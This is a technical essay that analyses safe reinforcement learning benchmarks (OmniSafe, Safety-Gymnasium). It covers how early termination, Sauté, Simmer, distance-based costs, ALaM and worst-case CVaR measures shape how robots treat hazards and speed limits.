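Early termination also limits the range of states an agent visits. In a small maze where lava ended the episode, a randomly moving agent visited far fewer places than one that could walk through the lava. Sun and colleagues therefore used a policy with a learned summary of its recent history to help it handle unfamiliar states. OmniSafe's versions apply early termination to PPO and TRPO with a budget of 25, so their setup is rather different.

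### Scores of exactly 25

These are OmniSafe's scores for early termination on the navigation tasks:

| Task | PPO: return | PPO: cost | TRPO: return | TRPO: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 16.03 | 19.17 ± 9.42 | 16.31 | 22.10 ± 6.13 |
| PointGoal2 | 6.09 | 25.00 ± 0.00 | 8.62 | 25.00 ± 0.00 |
| PointButton1 | 7.48 | 24.27 ± 3.95 | 9.52 | 25.00 ± 0.00 |
| PointButton2 | 6.94 | 25.00 ± 0.00 | 8.35 | 25.00 ± 0.00 |
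| CarGoal1 | 17.92 | 21.60 ± 0.83 | 22.09 | 17.97 ± 1.35 |
| CarGoal2 | 6.59 | 25.00 ± 0.00 | 7.12 | 23.37 ± 1.35 |
| CarButton1 | 4.47 | 25.00 ± 0.00 | 4.34 | 25.00 ± 0.00 |
| CarButton2 | 4.86 | 25.00 ± 0.00 | 5.07 | 25.00 ± 0.00 |

PPO and TRPO each have a cost of 25.00 ± 0.00 on five of the eight tasks, probably because OmniSafe ends an episode as soon as its cost reaches 25 and every evaluated episode on those tasks ended this way. Under Sun and colleagues' definition, an episode ends only when its cost exceeds the budget, which would give 26 with an indicator cost. PPO's cost of 24.27 ± 3.95 on PointButton1 also fits this explanation, since 30 episodes would produce exactly those figures if 29 stopped at 25 and one had a cost of 3.

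The software therefore enforced the limit by stopping the robot. A robot that drove through every hazard in its way would also have a cost of 25.00 ± 0.00, so the cost column can't show whether these agents learned to avoid hazards.

The returns are some evidence that the agents with early termination learned something. On CarButton1, PPO with early termination earned 4.47, while TRPO-Lagrangian earned −0.38 over full episodes. On the six tasks other than PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, TRPO with early termination earned more than every constrained algorithm that doesn't end episodes early, and PPO with early termination did so on five of the six.

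The agents with early termination also earned more return per unit of cost than plain TRPO, which ignores cost. On CarButton1, plain TRPO earned a return of 21.98 at a cost of 343.22, or 0.064 per unit of cost, while TRPO with early termination earned 0.174 per unit. On the five tasks where TRPO with early termination had a cost of exactly 25, its return per unit of cost was 1.7 to 3.1 times plain TRPO's. So these agents probably weren't just acting as recklessly as plain TRPO until their episodes were cut short, although plain TRPO is a weak baseline on this measure because it has no reason to limit cost.

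Cost per step would be more informative. A cost of 25 over 200 steps is five times as high per step as the same cost over the full 1,000. OmniSafe's training code logs the length of each finished episode along with its return and cost, but the published table omits the length.

The returns allow a rough estimate of cost per step under early termination. Plain TRPO averaged a reward of about 0.022 per step on CarButton1. If TRPO with early termination gained reward no faster than that, it needed at least 197 steps on average to reach its return of 4.34, so its cost was at most about 0.127 per step. Plain TRPO's cost was 0.343 per step and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 0.038. The early-termination robot may therefore have incurred over three times as much cost per step as the Lagrangian one, even though its total cost in the table is a third lower. It may also have incurred less per step, if its episodes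 lasted nearly the full 1,000 steps.

### Robots that cannot simply be reset

In simulation, the next episode begins with a new layout and a full budget. If episodes last about 200 steps, 1,000 steps of operation use up five budgets of 25, for a total cost of 125. If a designer chose 25 as the tolerable harm per 1,000 steps, early termination would not enforce that limit.

The step that uses up the budget is also unsafe by definition, so the episode ends with the robot inside a hazard, touching something fragile or pressing the wrong button. The benchmark records no further cost, but a real robot that switched off in a danger zone would still be in it. This may be acceptable for a small warehouse robot, because a worker can fetch it.

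Stopping does not protect other machines. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives landing a plane as an example of a task where safety should hold every time, and where success in 99% of attempts may not be enough. A plane that runs out of budget on its approach still has to land. Its controller would need to act before then, for example by keeping 5 of its 25 units of budget for getting to safety. Early termination teaches an agent nothing about getting to safety, because each training episode ends when the budget runs out.

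### Sauté: the remaining budget as an observation

Sauté, short for "safety augmented", lets the episode continue. Most constrained agents choose actions from the current state alone, so a robot that has already incurred a cost of 60 behaves as it would with a clean record. Sootla and colleagues add one number to the state, the remaining budget z:

z_next = (z − c) / γ, starting from z = d

Here c is the cost of the current step, d is the budget and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Later costs have less weight, so the leftover budget covers more of them, and dividing by γ accounts for this.

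A short run with d = 3 and, to make the effect visible, γ = 0.9:

| Step | Cost | Remaining budget afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.22 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.47 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.24 |

The total cost exceeds the budget of 3 at the fourth unsafe step, because the discounted costs of 1, 0.81, 0.73 and 0.59 add up to 3.13.

While z is at least 0, the agent earns its normal reward. Below 0, it receives a fixed penalty at every step instead. An infinite penalty would outweigh any reward, even if the chance of exceeding the budget were tiny, so the best policy would stay within the budget with probability one whenever that is possible. Training needs a finite penalty, and the best policy may then still have a small chance of exceeding the budget. Sootla and colleagues prove that the best achievable value approaches the infinite-penalty value as the penalty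 grows.

Sauté changes only the environment, so it works with PPO, TRPO and many other training algorithms. The budget is the starting value of z, and Sootla and colleagues found that a policy trained with one budget could generalize to others. A designer who wants a margin could therefore start each episode with a smaller z. In 2026, Tetteh and Fleming tested showing the agent its budget, with a focus on the worst episodes.

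However, the penalty gives an agent no incentive to avoid further violations once it has exceeded its budget. When z is negative, dividing by γ only makes it more negative, so the agent cannot get back within budget. It then receives the same penalty at each step whether it avoids the remaining hazards or drives through all of them.

### Simmer: a budget that moves

*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), by the same team, introduced Simmer, which keeps Sauté's extra observation but changes the budget on a schedule during training. A small initial budget discourages risky behaviour while the agent is still unskilled.

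OmniSafe's version adjusts the budget with a PID controller. The error is the current budget minus the agent's measured episode cost, so the controller raises the budget when the agent stays below it and lowers it when the agent exceeds it. Each change is at most 1, and the budget stays between almost zero and a fixed upper bound. With a proportional gain of 0.1 and the other terms ignored, an agent with a budget of 10 gets a new budget of 10.4 if its cost is 6, or 9.4 if its cost is 16.

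Simmer changes the limit during training, whereas PID-Lagrangian training keeps the limit fixed and adjusts the penalty. If an agent stays within its budget, Simmer gradually raises the budget to an upper bound, so it leaves no lasting margin below that bound. If the agent keeps exceeding its budget, Simmer lowers the budget, which makes it even harder to meet.

In OmniSafe's code, a lowered budget is also stricter than its nominal value. The extra observation starts at the budget divided by the upper bound, but each unit of cost subtracts 1 divided by the budget. With a budget of 20 and an upper bound of 25, the observation starts at 0.8 and falls by 0.05 per unit of cost, so without discounting the agent would run out of budget after 16 units rather than 20.

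### Sauté and Simmer on the navigation tasks

OmniSafe's scores, with return first and cost second:

| Task | PPO-Sauté | TRPO-Sauté | PPO-Simmer | TRPO-Simmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 7.1, 20.0 | 16.2, 29.9 | 8.3, 25.3 | 11.6, 30.0 |
| PointGoal2 | 0.8, 14.1 | 1.6, 19.0 | 0.6, 12.4 | 1.6, 14.9 |
| PointButton1 | −1.5, 22.6 | −3.1, 9.0 | −2.0, 12.8 | −1.4, 2.1 |
| PointButton2 | −1.4, 12.0 | −2.6, 17.3 | −1.7, 7.9 | −1.7, 6.7 |
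| CarGoal1 | 7.1, 21.7 | 16.7, 23.6 | 8.5, 19.0 | 15.1, 23.2 |
| CarGoal2 | 0.9, 20.0 | 1.8, 31.5 | 1.0, 27.3 | 0.9, 26.7 |
| CarButton1 | −1.7, 51.9 | −2.0, 6.2 | −0.6, 49.1 | −1.2, 17.3 |
| CarButton2 | −1.9, 47.3 | −2.6, 74.6 | −1.3, 52.3 | −1.0, 20.4 |

All 16 returns on the Button tasks are negative, so the low costs there are weak evidence of careful driving. The agents learned something useful only on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1.

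They also failed to keep every episode within budget. The average cost was above 25 in 11 of the 32 cases. Even where the average was lower, the standard deviation shows that some agents exceeded the budget in some episodes. If every episode had a cost between 0 and 25, the standard deviation could not exceed 12.5, but PPO-Sauté's was higher than that on six of the eight tasks. On PointGoal2 its cost was 14.06 ± 30.21, which is possible only if at least one episode had a cost of about 79 or more. Such overruns are to be expected when the penalty stops growing after the budget runs out.

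OmniSafe's *Case Study* is more favourable. It compares costs throughout training on four tasks and finds that PPO-Sauté has smaller extremes and a safer distribution than PPO-Lagrangian. But the comparison leaves out data points more than three standard deviations from the mean, which can remove exactly the rare, high-cost episodes that a per-episode budget should prevent.

### The cluster near 16 on the velocity tasks

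All three designs did better when the robot only had to run without going too fast:

| Task | PPO, early termination | TRPO, early termination | PPO-Sauté | TRPO-Sauté | PPO-Simmer | TRPO-Simmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2802, 0.2 | 3053, 0.4 | 2979, 16.8 | 2508, 8.0 | 2945, 16.2 | 3019, 16.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 2447, 3.5 | 2556, 0.1 | 2901, 16.2 | 2522, 7.6 | 2922, 16.1 | 2738, 16.4 |
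| Hopper | 1643, 0.8 | 1646, 0.4 | 1651, 17.9 | 1368, 10.4 | 1700, 17.0 | 1608, 16.3 |
| Humanoid | 6321, 0.0 | 6332, 0.0 | 6401, 17.1 | 5759, 15.8 | 6402, 11.1 | 6411, 13.0 |
| Swimmer | 33, 24.2 | 39, 23.2 | 36, 3.4 | 35, 10.2 | 78, 1.0 | 51, 0.0 |
| Walker2d | 2196, 7.6 | 2080, 13.7 | 2411, 18.9 | 2549, 13.2 | 3188, 17.1 | 3157, 17.1 |

Early termination kept costs near zero on Ant, Hopper and Humanoid, so agents trained with it can learn to avoid cost and don't always need to be stopped. A running robot earns reward at every step and loses all remaining reward if the episode ends early. It can also stay safe by controlling its own speed, whatever the layout. But on Swimmer, costs of 24.2 and 23.2 suggest that the budget ran out in most episodes, as on the Button tasks.

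Of the 18 average costs for PPO-Sauté and the two Simmer agents on these tasks, 11 lie between 16.1 and 17.2. On HalfCheetah, PPO-Sauté's cost was 16.20 ± 0.60 and PPO-Simmer's was 16.14 ± 0.14. Episode costs are whole numbers, and whole numbers that average 16.14 must have a standard deviation of at least 0.35. The ±0.14 must therefore describe differences between seeds, and single episodes may vary much more.

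Agents that settle this consistently below 25 could be following a stricter internal limit. The Sauté code in OmniSafe (2023) does compute one. It takes a configured budget B, an episode length T and the discount factor γ, and sets the internal budget to

B × (1 − γᵀ) / ((1 − γ)T)

This converts an undiscounted total into a discounted one, assuming that cost arrives evenly. An agent that spreads its cost evenly can therefore still incur the full B. The limit is lower than B for an agent that incurs its cost early and higher for one that incurs it late.

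For example, B = 25, T = 1,000 and γ = 0.999 give an internal budget of 15.8. The budget runs out on the 16th unsafe step if all the unsafe steps come at the start of the episode, but 42 fit if they all come at the end. With γ = 0.9999, the internal budget would be 23.8, and timing would matter much less.

A running robot that used up its budget at the start could therefore finish with a cost near 16, and a learning agent that discounts future reward has some reason to exceed the speed limit early. But the code reads B and γ from a configuration file, so the benchmark may have used other values, and the average costs don't show when the robots exceeded the limit. TRPO-Sauté also counts against this explanation, because it runs through the same code, yet its costs on HalfCheetah and Ant were only 7.61 and 8.04. Simmer's double tightening can't explain the cluster either, because PPO-Sauté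 has no moving budget, and Simmer's controller would keep raising the budget of an agent that stayed below it.

The cluster is therefore unexplained. It may be boundary-hugging against an internal limit, but the extra cost didn't clearly bring more reward. On Ant, TRPO with early termination got slightly more reward at a cost of 0.40 than TRPO-Simmer did at 16.52.

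## Costs that begin only at contact: hazard edges and speed limits

Skirting a limit incurs no cost, so detecting it requires another measure that depends on position or speed. For one of the running robots, the reward is almost a direct measure of speed. It shows that several algorithms trained agents to run close to the speed limit while using less than half of their cost budget.

### Where each cost begins

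Safety-Gymnasium's *Geom*, the documentation page for fixed objects, gives the raw cost of a hazard as

k × (size − distance), when distance ≤ size

where k is a constant, size is the hazard's radius, and distance runs from the agent to the hazard's centre. The radius is 0.2 in OmniSafe's code for model-based algorithms, which learn to predict the environment.

This raw cost grows as the robot goes deeper, from 0 at the rim to 0.2k at the centre. The default indicator setting then turns any positive cost into 1, which removes the information about depth. Horizon Robotics' *Source code for alf.environments.suite_safety_gym* (2020), which connects Safety Gym to another training library, describes the same conversion for the older environments. A robot exactly on the rim can follow it without incurring any cost.

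The documentation doesn't specify which point on the robot the distance is measured from. A single distance is most likely measured from near the middle of the body, not from the part nearest the hazard. If so, a robot can drive with almost half its body over a hazard without incurring a cost.

Solid objects have a stricter rule, because any contact counts. A robot incurs cost by touching a pillar, and Ray and colleagues describe a cost for touching or moving a vase. In the Button tasks, wrong presses incur no cost for a short grace period after the robot presses the right button. In the Circle tasks, a robot incurs cost by crossing a wall outwards. Level 1 of the Push task includes one pillar that carries no cost, according to Safety-Gymnasium.

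In Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* tasks, the cost is also 1 on any step when the robot's speed exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. To set each threshold, the developers trained an unconstrained PPO agent for 1 million steps and took half the highest speed it reached. For Swimmer, only forward speed counts, because the robot moves by swinging from side to side.

| Robot | Speed limit, first version | Speed limit, current version |
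|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.373 | 0.740 |
| Ant | 2.575 | 2.622 |
| Humanoid | 2.348 | 1.415 |
| Walker2d | 1.708 | 2.342 |
| HalfCheetah | 2.880 | 3.210 |
| Swimmer | 0.048 | 0.228 |

Between versions, Hopper's limit doubled, Swimmer's rose almost fivefold, and Humanoid's fell by 40%. These limits depend on how fast one training run made each robot move, not on the speed at which a fall or collision would cause damage. Setting limits this way does make them likely to bind, because a robot that ignores its limit can move about twice as fast.

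### Why the shortest safe path touches the hazard

Suppose a robot's goal is 2 units away and a hazard with a radius of 0.2 lies exactly halfway. The shortest path that avoids cost runs straight to the hazard's rim, follows the rim for a short distance, and then runs straight to the goal. If the robot goes round a circle of radius r, its path has length

L(r) = 2√(1 − r²) + 2r arcsin(r)

The first term is the length of the two straight pieces, and the second is the length of the arc. At the rim, r is 0.2 and the path is 2.040 long. If the robot stays 0.1 farther out, r is 0.3 and the path is 2.091 long, about 2.5% more.

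If the benchmark measures distance from the robot's centre, this wider path is also the one a round robot with a radius of 0.1 would need to keep its whole body out of the hazard. On the shorter path, almost half of its body would be inside the hazard.

The derivative of L is 2 arcsin(r), or about 0.40 at the rim, so each extra centimetre of margin adds about 4 millimetres to the path. With an indicator cost, the margin's only benefit is a lower risk of accidentally entering the hazard. A robot with perfect control would therefore do best with no margin.

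Trained agents don't have perfect control. Suppose a robot's closest approach to a hazard is normally distributed around the distance it intends, with a standard deviation of 0.02. To enter the hazard on only 2.5% of passes, it has to aim 0.039 outside the rim. If its errors were half as large, it could aim half as far out. This margin doesn't depend on how much harm the hazard represents, so a robot would keep the same distance from a puddle as from a pit unless the designer set a different cost limit for each.

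However, path length alone gives the robot only a weak incentive to pass close to hazards. Even if every trip had a hazard in the middle, keeping a margin of 0.1 would reduce the number of trips by only about 2.5%. That would lower TRPO-Lagrangian's return on PointGoal1, which was 18.5 with a standard deviation of 3.8, by about 0.5. An agent could easily finish training before it learned to give up its margin.

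Cutting straight through a single hazard doesn't save much either. The robot travels 0.4 units inside the hazard to shorten its path by 0.04, so at constant speed it incurs ten units of cost for each step it saves. Plain TRPO earned about 0.027 of return per step on PointGoal1, so each unit of cost gains the robot roughly 0.003 of return. The gain estimated from the scores on that task was closer to 0.3, about a hundred times as much.

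The length of a detour round one hazard therefore can't explain most of the gain from incurring cost. A robot may have to brake and turn to go round, several hazards may block the way together, or the goal may be right beside a hazard. The constrained agents may also have learned the task less well. The geometry determines the best path, but trained robots may not follow it closely.

### Reading HalfCheetah's speed from its return

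HalfCheetah is a flat, two-legged running robot. According to Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah*, the documentation for the underlying simulation, its reward at each step is

r = v − 0.1‖a‖²

where v is forward speed and a is the list of six joint torques, each between −1 and 1. The second term charges the robot for effort. That page covers a newer version than the one behind the velocity tasks, but Gymnasium gives the same weight of 0.1 for the older one.

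Every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so dividing the return by 1,000 gives the average speed minus the average penalty for effort. That penalty can't be negative, so the result is a minimum for the average speed. The last column below gives this minimum as a percentage of the speed limit, 3.21. The returns and costs are OmniSafe's scores after 10 million training steps, and the percentages are inferred from the returns.

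| Algorithm | Return | Cost | Average speed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 2,965 | 2.4 | 92% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2,946 | 3.4 | 92% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2,885 | 9.0 | 90% |
| CUP | 2,851 | 4.3 | 89% |
| PPO-PID | 2,838 | 8.1 | 88% |
| TRPO-PID | 2,797 | 11.2 | 87% |
| CPO | 2,786 | 4.7 | 87% |
| RCPO | 2,441 | 9.0 | 76% |
| P3O | 2,118 | 27.6 | 66% |
| PCPO | 1,678 | 19.1 | 52% |
| PPO (ignores cost) | 6,922 | 919.2 | 216% |

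The first seven algorithms used between 2 and 11 of the 25 units of cost allowed, yet their average speeds were at least 87% of the speed limit. Those averages can't have been much above the limit either. TRPO-PID's agents exceeded it on about 1.1% of steps, and even if they moved at twice the limit on those steps, that would add only about 1% to their average speed.

The true figures are probably higher than the minimums in the table, because running incurs an effort penalty. If that penalty averaged 0.1 per step for FOCOPS's agents, they ran at 95% or 96% of the limit.

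A robot could reach the same average speed by alternating between standing still and sprinting, but it would incur much more cost. FOCOPS's average speed was at most about 0.25 below the limit. A step at less than 80% of the limit is at least 0.64 below it, so at most about 40% of steps can have been that slow.

The average may also understate how close most runs came to the limit. FOCOPS's return has a standard deviation of 290, but a robot that never broke the speed limit could earn at most 3,210. If the standard deviation describes differences between training runs, a few slow runs must have pulled the average down. For example, four runs with a return of 3,110 and one with 2,384 would give the published mean and standard deviation, and the four faster robots would have run at 97% of the limit or more.

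PCPO's cost of 19.1 is much closer to the cost limit, but its average speed was at most 71% of the speed limit, even assuming the maximum effort penalty of 0.6 per step.

### Why agents left so much budget unspent

In theory, the first seven algorithms should have produced agents that used all 25 units of the budget, as long as running faster earned more reward. One possible reason they didn't is that using the remaining units would have added so little reward.

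Suppose a robot's speed is normally distributed across steps, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its average speed must be 0.28 below the limit for it to exceed the limit on only 2.4 steps in 1,000, but can be 0.20 below if it uses the full budget of 25 steps. Using the full budget therefore raises the average speed by less than 0.09 and the return by less than 90, or about 3%. FOCOPS's return varied by more than three times that amount.

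The measured cost may also depend on how the agent is evaluated. During training, an agent adds random variation to its actions to discover better ones. If the evaluation removed some of this variation, the robot's speed would become steadier. In the example, an agent with an average cost of 25 in training would have a cost of about 2.6 if the standard deviation of its speed fell from 0.1 to 0.07. A final score far below the cost limit could therefore come from an agent whose training cost was right at the limit.

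A third possibility is that training ended at a low point in an oscillation, as probably happened in some PPO-Lagrangian runs on Walker2d. The final scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but in all three cases the agent still runs close to the speed limit.

### The other running robots

OmniSafe's remaining scores for the Lagrangian and trust-region algorithms are below, with return first and cost second:

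| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-PID | TRPO-PID | CPO | PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3262, 12.1 | 3042, 19.5 | 3213, 14.3 | 3053, 15.2 | 3099, 14.1 | 2257, 10.4 |
| Hopper | 962, 14.0 | 1392, 11.2 | 1713, 9.0 | 1179, 18.8 | 1714, 13.4 | 1551, 15.5 |
| Humanoid | 6624, 5.9 | 6551, 59.6 | 6579, 3.8 | 6408, 7.4 | 6465, 0.2 | 5852, 0.2 |
| Swimmer | 65, 28.0 | 81, 22.2 | 91, 19.1 | 70, 20.5 | 65, 18.2 | 54, 17.3 |
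| Walker2d | 2982, 13.5 | 3207, 15.0 | 2183, 14.1 | 2708, 9.6 | 2075, 21.9 | 1803, 18.8 |

CPO exceeded the cost limit of 25 on all eight navigation tasks but stayed below it on all six velocity tasks. Across TRPO-PID, TRPO-Lagrangian, PPO-Lagrangian, FOCOPS, CPO, PCPO, P3O and CUP, average costs were above the limit in 52 of 64 navigation scores but only 5 of 48 velocity scores. A running robot faces the same conditions in every episode, while navigation layouts are random, so a small batch of episodes gives a much better estimate of cost in the velocity tasks.

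TRPO-Lagrangian's mean cost of 59.6 on Humanoid exceeds the limit by more than any other result in the table. The standard deviation is 117, almost twice the mean, which is about what one high-cost run and four with no cost would produce. The mean therefore probably doesn't reflect the algorithm's usual behaviour on the task.

Judging by their scores, some agents ran even closer to the speed limit on Hopper than on HalfCheetah. CPO, CUP and PPO-PID earned returns of 1,714, 1,716 and 1,713, with costs between 7 and 14. The returns are so similar that the agents may have reached a common ceiling. If Hopper's reward is its forward speed plus 1 for every step it stays upright, as in the standard version of the robot, an agent running at the speed limit would earn at most 1,740. All three agents would then have averaged at least 96% of the speed limit.

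This kind of inference fails for Swimmer. Plain TRPO reached a return of 125 there and exceeded the speed limit on about 177 steps per episode. If the reward is mostly forward speed, the robot's average speed was only about 55% of the limit. Its speed presumably rises and falls with each stroke, so the peaks cross the limit.

### Measuring skirting around hazards

In the Goal task, the return doesn't show how closely the robot skirts hazards, because reward depends only on progress towards the goal. Measuring this requires the robot's position at every step.

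OmniSafe's documentation includes a script that renders videos of saved agents, and a researcher could also record the distance to the nearest hazard. An agent that skirts hazards should have many closest approaches just over 0.2 from a hazard's centre and few between, say, 0.3 and 0.4, while one that drives through the middle of hazards would have many below 0.2.

Closeness to a hazard would not be enough evidence that the cost rule shaped an agent's path, because a crowded arena can force any robot through narrow gaps. If, on the same layout, a constrained agent passed just outside a hazard's edge where an unconstrained agent drove through the hazard, the cost rule would be the likely cause.

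### Charging for distance

The simplest way to create a margin is to enlarge the hazard during training. If the cost started 0.3 from the centre instead of 0.2, the best path would follow the larger circle and leave a margin of 0.1. A designer who wants HalfCheetah's speed to stay below 3.21 could train it with a limit of 2.9. The agent may still stay close to the new edge, but the designer has chosen how far that edge is from the danger. This method also keeps the indicator costs that Ubisoft recommends for their simplicity.

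*AutoCost* tested two other changes to remove the violations that remained with a cost limit of zero. The first was a negative limit. Cost can't be negative, so no policy can meet such a limit, and every CPO update aims to reduce cost. CPO came close to zero violations with a limit of −0.1 and reached zero with a limit of −1, but its reward dropped significantly. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had with a limit of zero.

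The second change was to charge the agent for getting closer to danger:

c = max(D_before − D_now, 0)

where D is the distance to the nearest unsafe object. Moving away costs nothing, and the payments for approaching add up to the total distance closed. Suppose a robot starts 0.8 from a hazard's rim and passes it at a distance of m. Its cost is then 0.8 − m, so a margin of 0.1 lowers the cost from 0.8 to 0.7. Unlike an indicator, this cost gives the agent a reason to stay farther away even if it never slips.

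CPO quickly reached zero violations but earned much less reward, while PPO-Lagrangian ended with almost no violations and a satisfactory reward. *AutoCost* describes the cost function as very conservative because it assigns a cost whenever the agent moves toward a hazard, at any distance. In a crowded arena, moving away from one hazard often means approaching another, so much of the cost comes from ordinary travel.

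A distance-based cost also needs a new limit. A limit of 25 is easy to interpret when it counts unsafe steps, but not when it measures approach to hazards, because that total depends on how far the robot travels. The designer then has to decide how much task reward to give up for staying away from hazards, which is the kind of choice Ray and colleagues wanted constraints to avoid.

*AutoCost*'s main proposal is to search for a cost function automatically. A neural network with 41 parameters produces an extra cost, which the algorithm adds to the ordinary one. The search starts with 50 random networks and trains both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian agents with each. It keeps the 10% of networks whose agents have the fewest violations, makes altered copies of them, and repeats. Agents trained with the resulting cost function reached zero violations in all the environments tested and performed comparably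 to the baselines.

However, the search selects for zero violations, not distance from hazards. Once more than 10% of the networks produce agents with no violations, it keeps those whose agents earn the most reward. If shorter paths earn more reward, this favours cost functions that leave only enough margin to prevent violations.

### Predicting contact

Cost shaping, the safety factor in the 2017 version of CPO, was another way to make cost start before contact. It added the predicted chance of failure to the agent's cost. If a robot spends 40 steps beside a hazard, with an estimated 10% chance at each step of entering it soon, those steps add 4 to its cost even if it never enters. The 2019 baselines lacked this predictor, so their agents had no such reason to keep away.

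Because the predictor predicts a fixed number of steps ahead, it starts discouraging a fast robot farther from the hazard than a slow one. But its estimate of the agent's chance of failing near the edge falls as the agent becomes more precise, so the agent can move closer without extra cost. The margin still depends on the agent's errors and not on the harm.

Reachability methods check whether a robot in a given state will ever become unsafe if it continues with its current policy. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the general idea using a function h(x), which is positive in unsafe states and zero or negative in safe ones. A feasibility function F(x) is then zero or negative exactly when the robot will stay safe from state x onwards.

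F can be the discounted sum of future indicator costs. It can also be a value from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which in its basic form is the highest value that h will reach. For a hazard with a radius of 0.2, h could be 0.2 minus the distance to the centre. The reachability value is then −0.05 for a robot that will pass 0.25 from the centre and −0.3 for one that will pass 0.5 from it, while the sum of indicator costs is 0 for both.

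Reachability can therefore preserve the distance information that an indicator discards. The usual constraint, F(x) ≤ 0, still does not distinguish between the two robots, but a designer who wanted a margin of 0.1 in the arena's units could require F(x) ≤ −0.1. RESPO, from Ganai and colleagues' *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), is a reachability method, and Zhang and colleagues cite it among the methods that apply a constraint at every state.

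### A multiplier for every state

Zhang and colleagues object to using a single Lagrange multiplier, λ, for the whole arena. A λ high enough to keep a robot out of hazards may make it too cautious elsewhere, but lowering λ to suit open ground may leave it too low near danger. Their method, ALaM, uses a neural network to set a separate multiplier λ(x) for each state.

An earlier method called FAC used such a network, but its training oscillated. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons. First, a neural network tends to produce similar outputs for similar inputs, so raising the multiplier inside a hazard also raises it just outside, which penalizes the robot too heavily in a safe region. Second, once the policy stops visiting the hazard, training on other states can erase the high multiplier there, although the hazard is still dangerous.

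Together, these effects could produce swings like those described earlier, but in the robot's distance from the hazard. The penalty would spread beyond the hazard's edge and push the robot away, then fade while the robot is elsewhere, and the robot would return.

ALaM makes two changes to reduce the oscillation. It adds a squared penalty, (ρ/2)F(x)², which responds to a violation immediately while the multiplier catches up. It also calculates what the multiplier should be in each sampled state,

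λ_target(x) = max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x))

and trains the network to match these targets. FAC instead adjusts the network's parameters in the direction that raises λ where violations occur, and such an adjustment can change λ elsewhere in unintended ways. In ALaM, the strength ρ starts low and increases by 1% whenever violations remain too large, up to a maximum of 5.

Zhang and colleagues tested ALaM on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each, using soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses stored experience. They report that ALaM had the best overall balance of return and cost among the methods they compared. SAC with a PID multiplier oscillated less than SAC with an ordinary one, but often earned a lower final return. When they replaced ALaM's targets with the kind of update FAC uses, training oscillated more.

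The constraint in these experiments was much tighter than the usual one. In theory, ALaM allows no future cost from any state, but in practice Zhang and colleagues allowed a discounted total of 0.1 by default to prevent excessive caution. With their discount factor of 0.99, that total corresponds to a steady rate of one unsafe step per 1,000. The benchmark's usual limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000 corresponds to a total of 2.5.

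Their proof that the method finds the best policy also requires the return to be a concave function of the policy and F to be convex, conditions that neural network policies don't generally satisfy. It also assumes that the networks can represent the required functions exactly.

Heatmaps from the Goal task show that ALaM's multiplier rises in the area around an obstacle as the robot's speed increases, because a faster robot needs more distance to brake. Inside the obstacle, the multiplier falls as speed increases, because a faster robot leaves sooner. FAC's multiplier distinguishes safe from dangerous areas less clearly, and at high speed it marks almost everything as dangerous.

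An extra penalty just outside a hazard might suit a designer who wants a margin, but in FAC the width of the penalized area depends on how the network generalizes, not on the designer's choice. ALaM ties the width to braking distance, which is more useful but still doesn't reflect how harmful the hazard is. A slow robot that can stop or turn in time would have little reason to stay away from the edge.

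## What average episode cost leaves out: the 2026 study of worst-case episodes

An agent can have an average cost of exactly 25 while a few of its episodes cost hundreds. In a preprint from October 2026, Tetteh and Fleming measured the cost of trained agents' worst episodes, then tried to bring those episodes within the limit without reducing return. They failed on every navigation task they tried but mostly succeeded on velocity tasks.

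### The average of the worst tenth

Their measure is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. CVaR 0.1 is the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes. If C₁ to C₁₀₀ are the costs of 100 episodes, sorted from lowest to highest, then

CVaR 0.1 = (C₉₁ + C₉₂ + … + C₁₀₀) / 10

In the study's example of 90 episodes with a cost of 0 and 10 with a cost of 100, the mean is 10 but CVaR 0.1 is 100. The two-route robot's mean cost is 25, but its CVaR 0.1 is 60 because it takes the straight route in more than a tenth of its episodes.

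Costs can't be negative, so the total cost of the worst ten episodes can't exceed the total for all hundred. CVaR 0.1 is therefore at most ten times the mean. It equals the mean if every episode has the same cost, and is ten times the mean if all the cost falls in a tenth of the episodes, as in the example.

Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe if its CVaR 0.1 is no higher than the usual limit of 25. This is stricter than the benchmark's constraint, but it still allows some episodes above 25. For example, the worst ten episodes average exactly 25 if nine of them each have a cost of 20 and the other has a cost of 70.

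### Worst episodes on the navigation tasks

The first experiment covered five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks. After training, each agent ran for 100 episodes, each with a new layout. It took its policy's average action, without the random variation used in training. Most results combine three training runs. The last column below, calculated from the published averages, is the share of total cost that came from the worst tenth of episodes.

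| Task and algorithm | Return | Mean cost | CVaR 0.1 | Share of cost in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 24% |
| PointGoal1, TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 23% |
| PointGoal1, FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 26% |
| PointGoal1, PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 42% |
| PointGoal1, CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 73% |
| PointGoal2, TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 40% |
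| PointGoal2, SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 89% |
| PointButton1, FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 29% |
| PointButton1, TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 45% |

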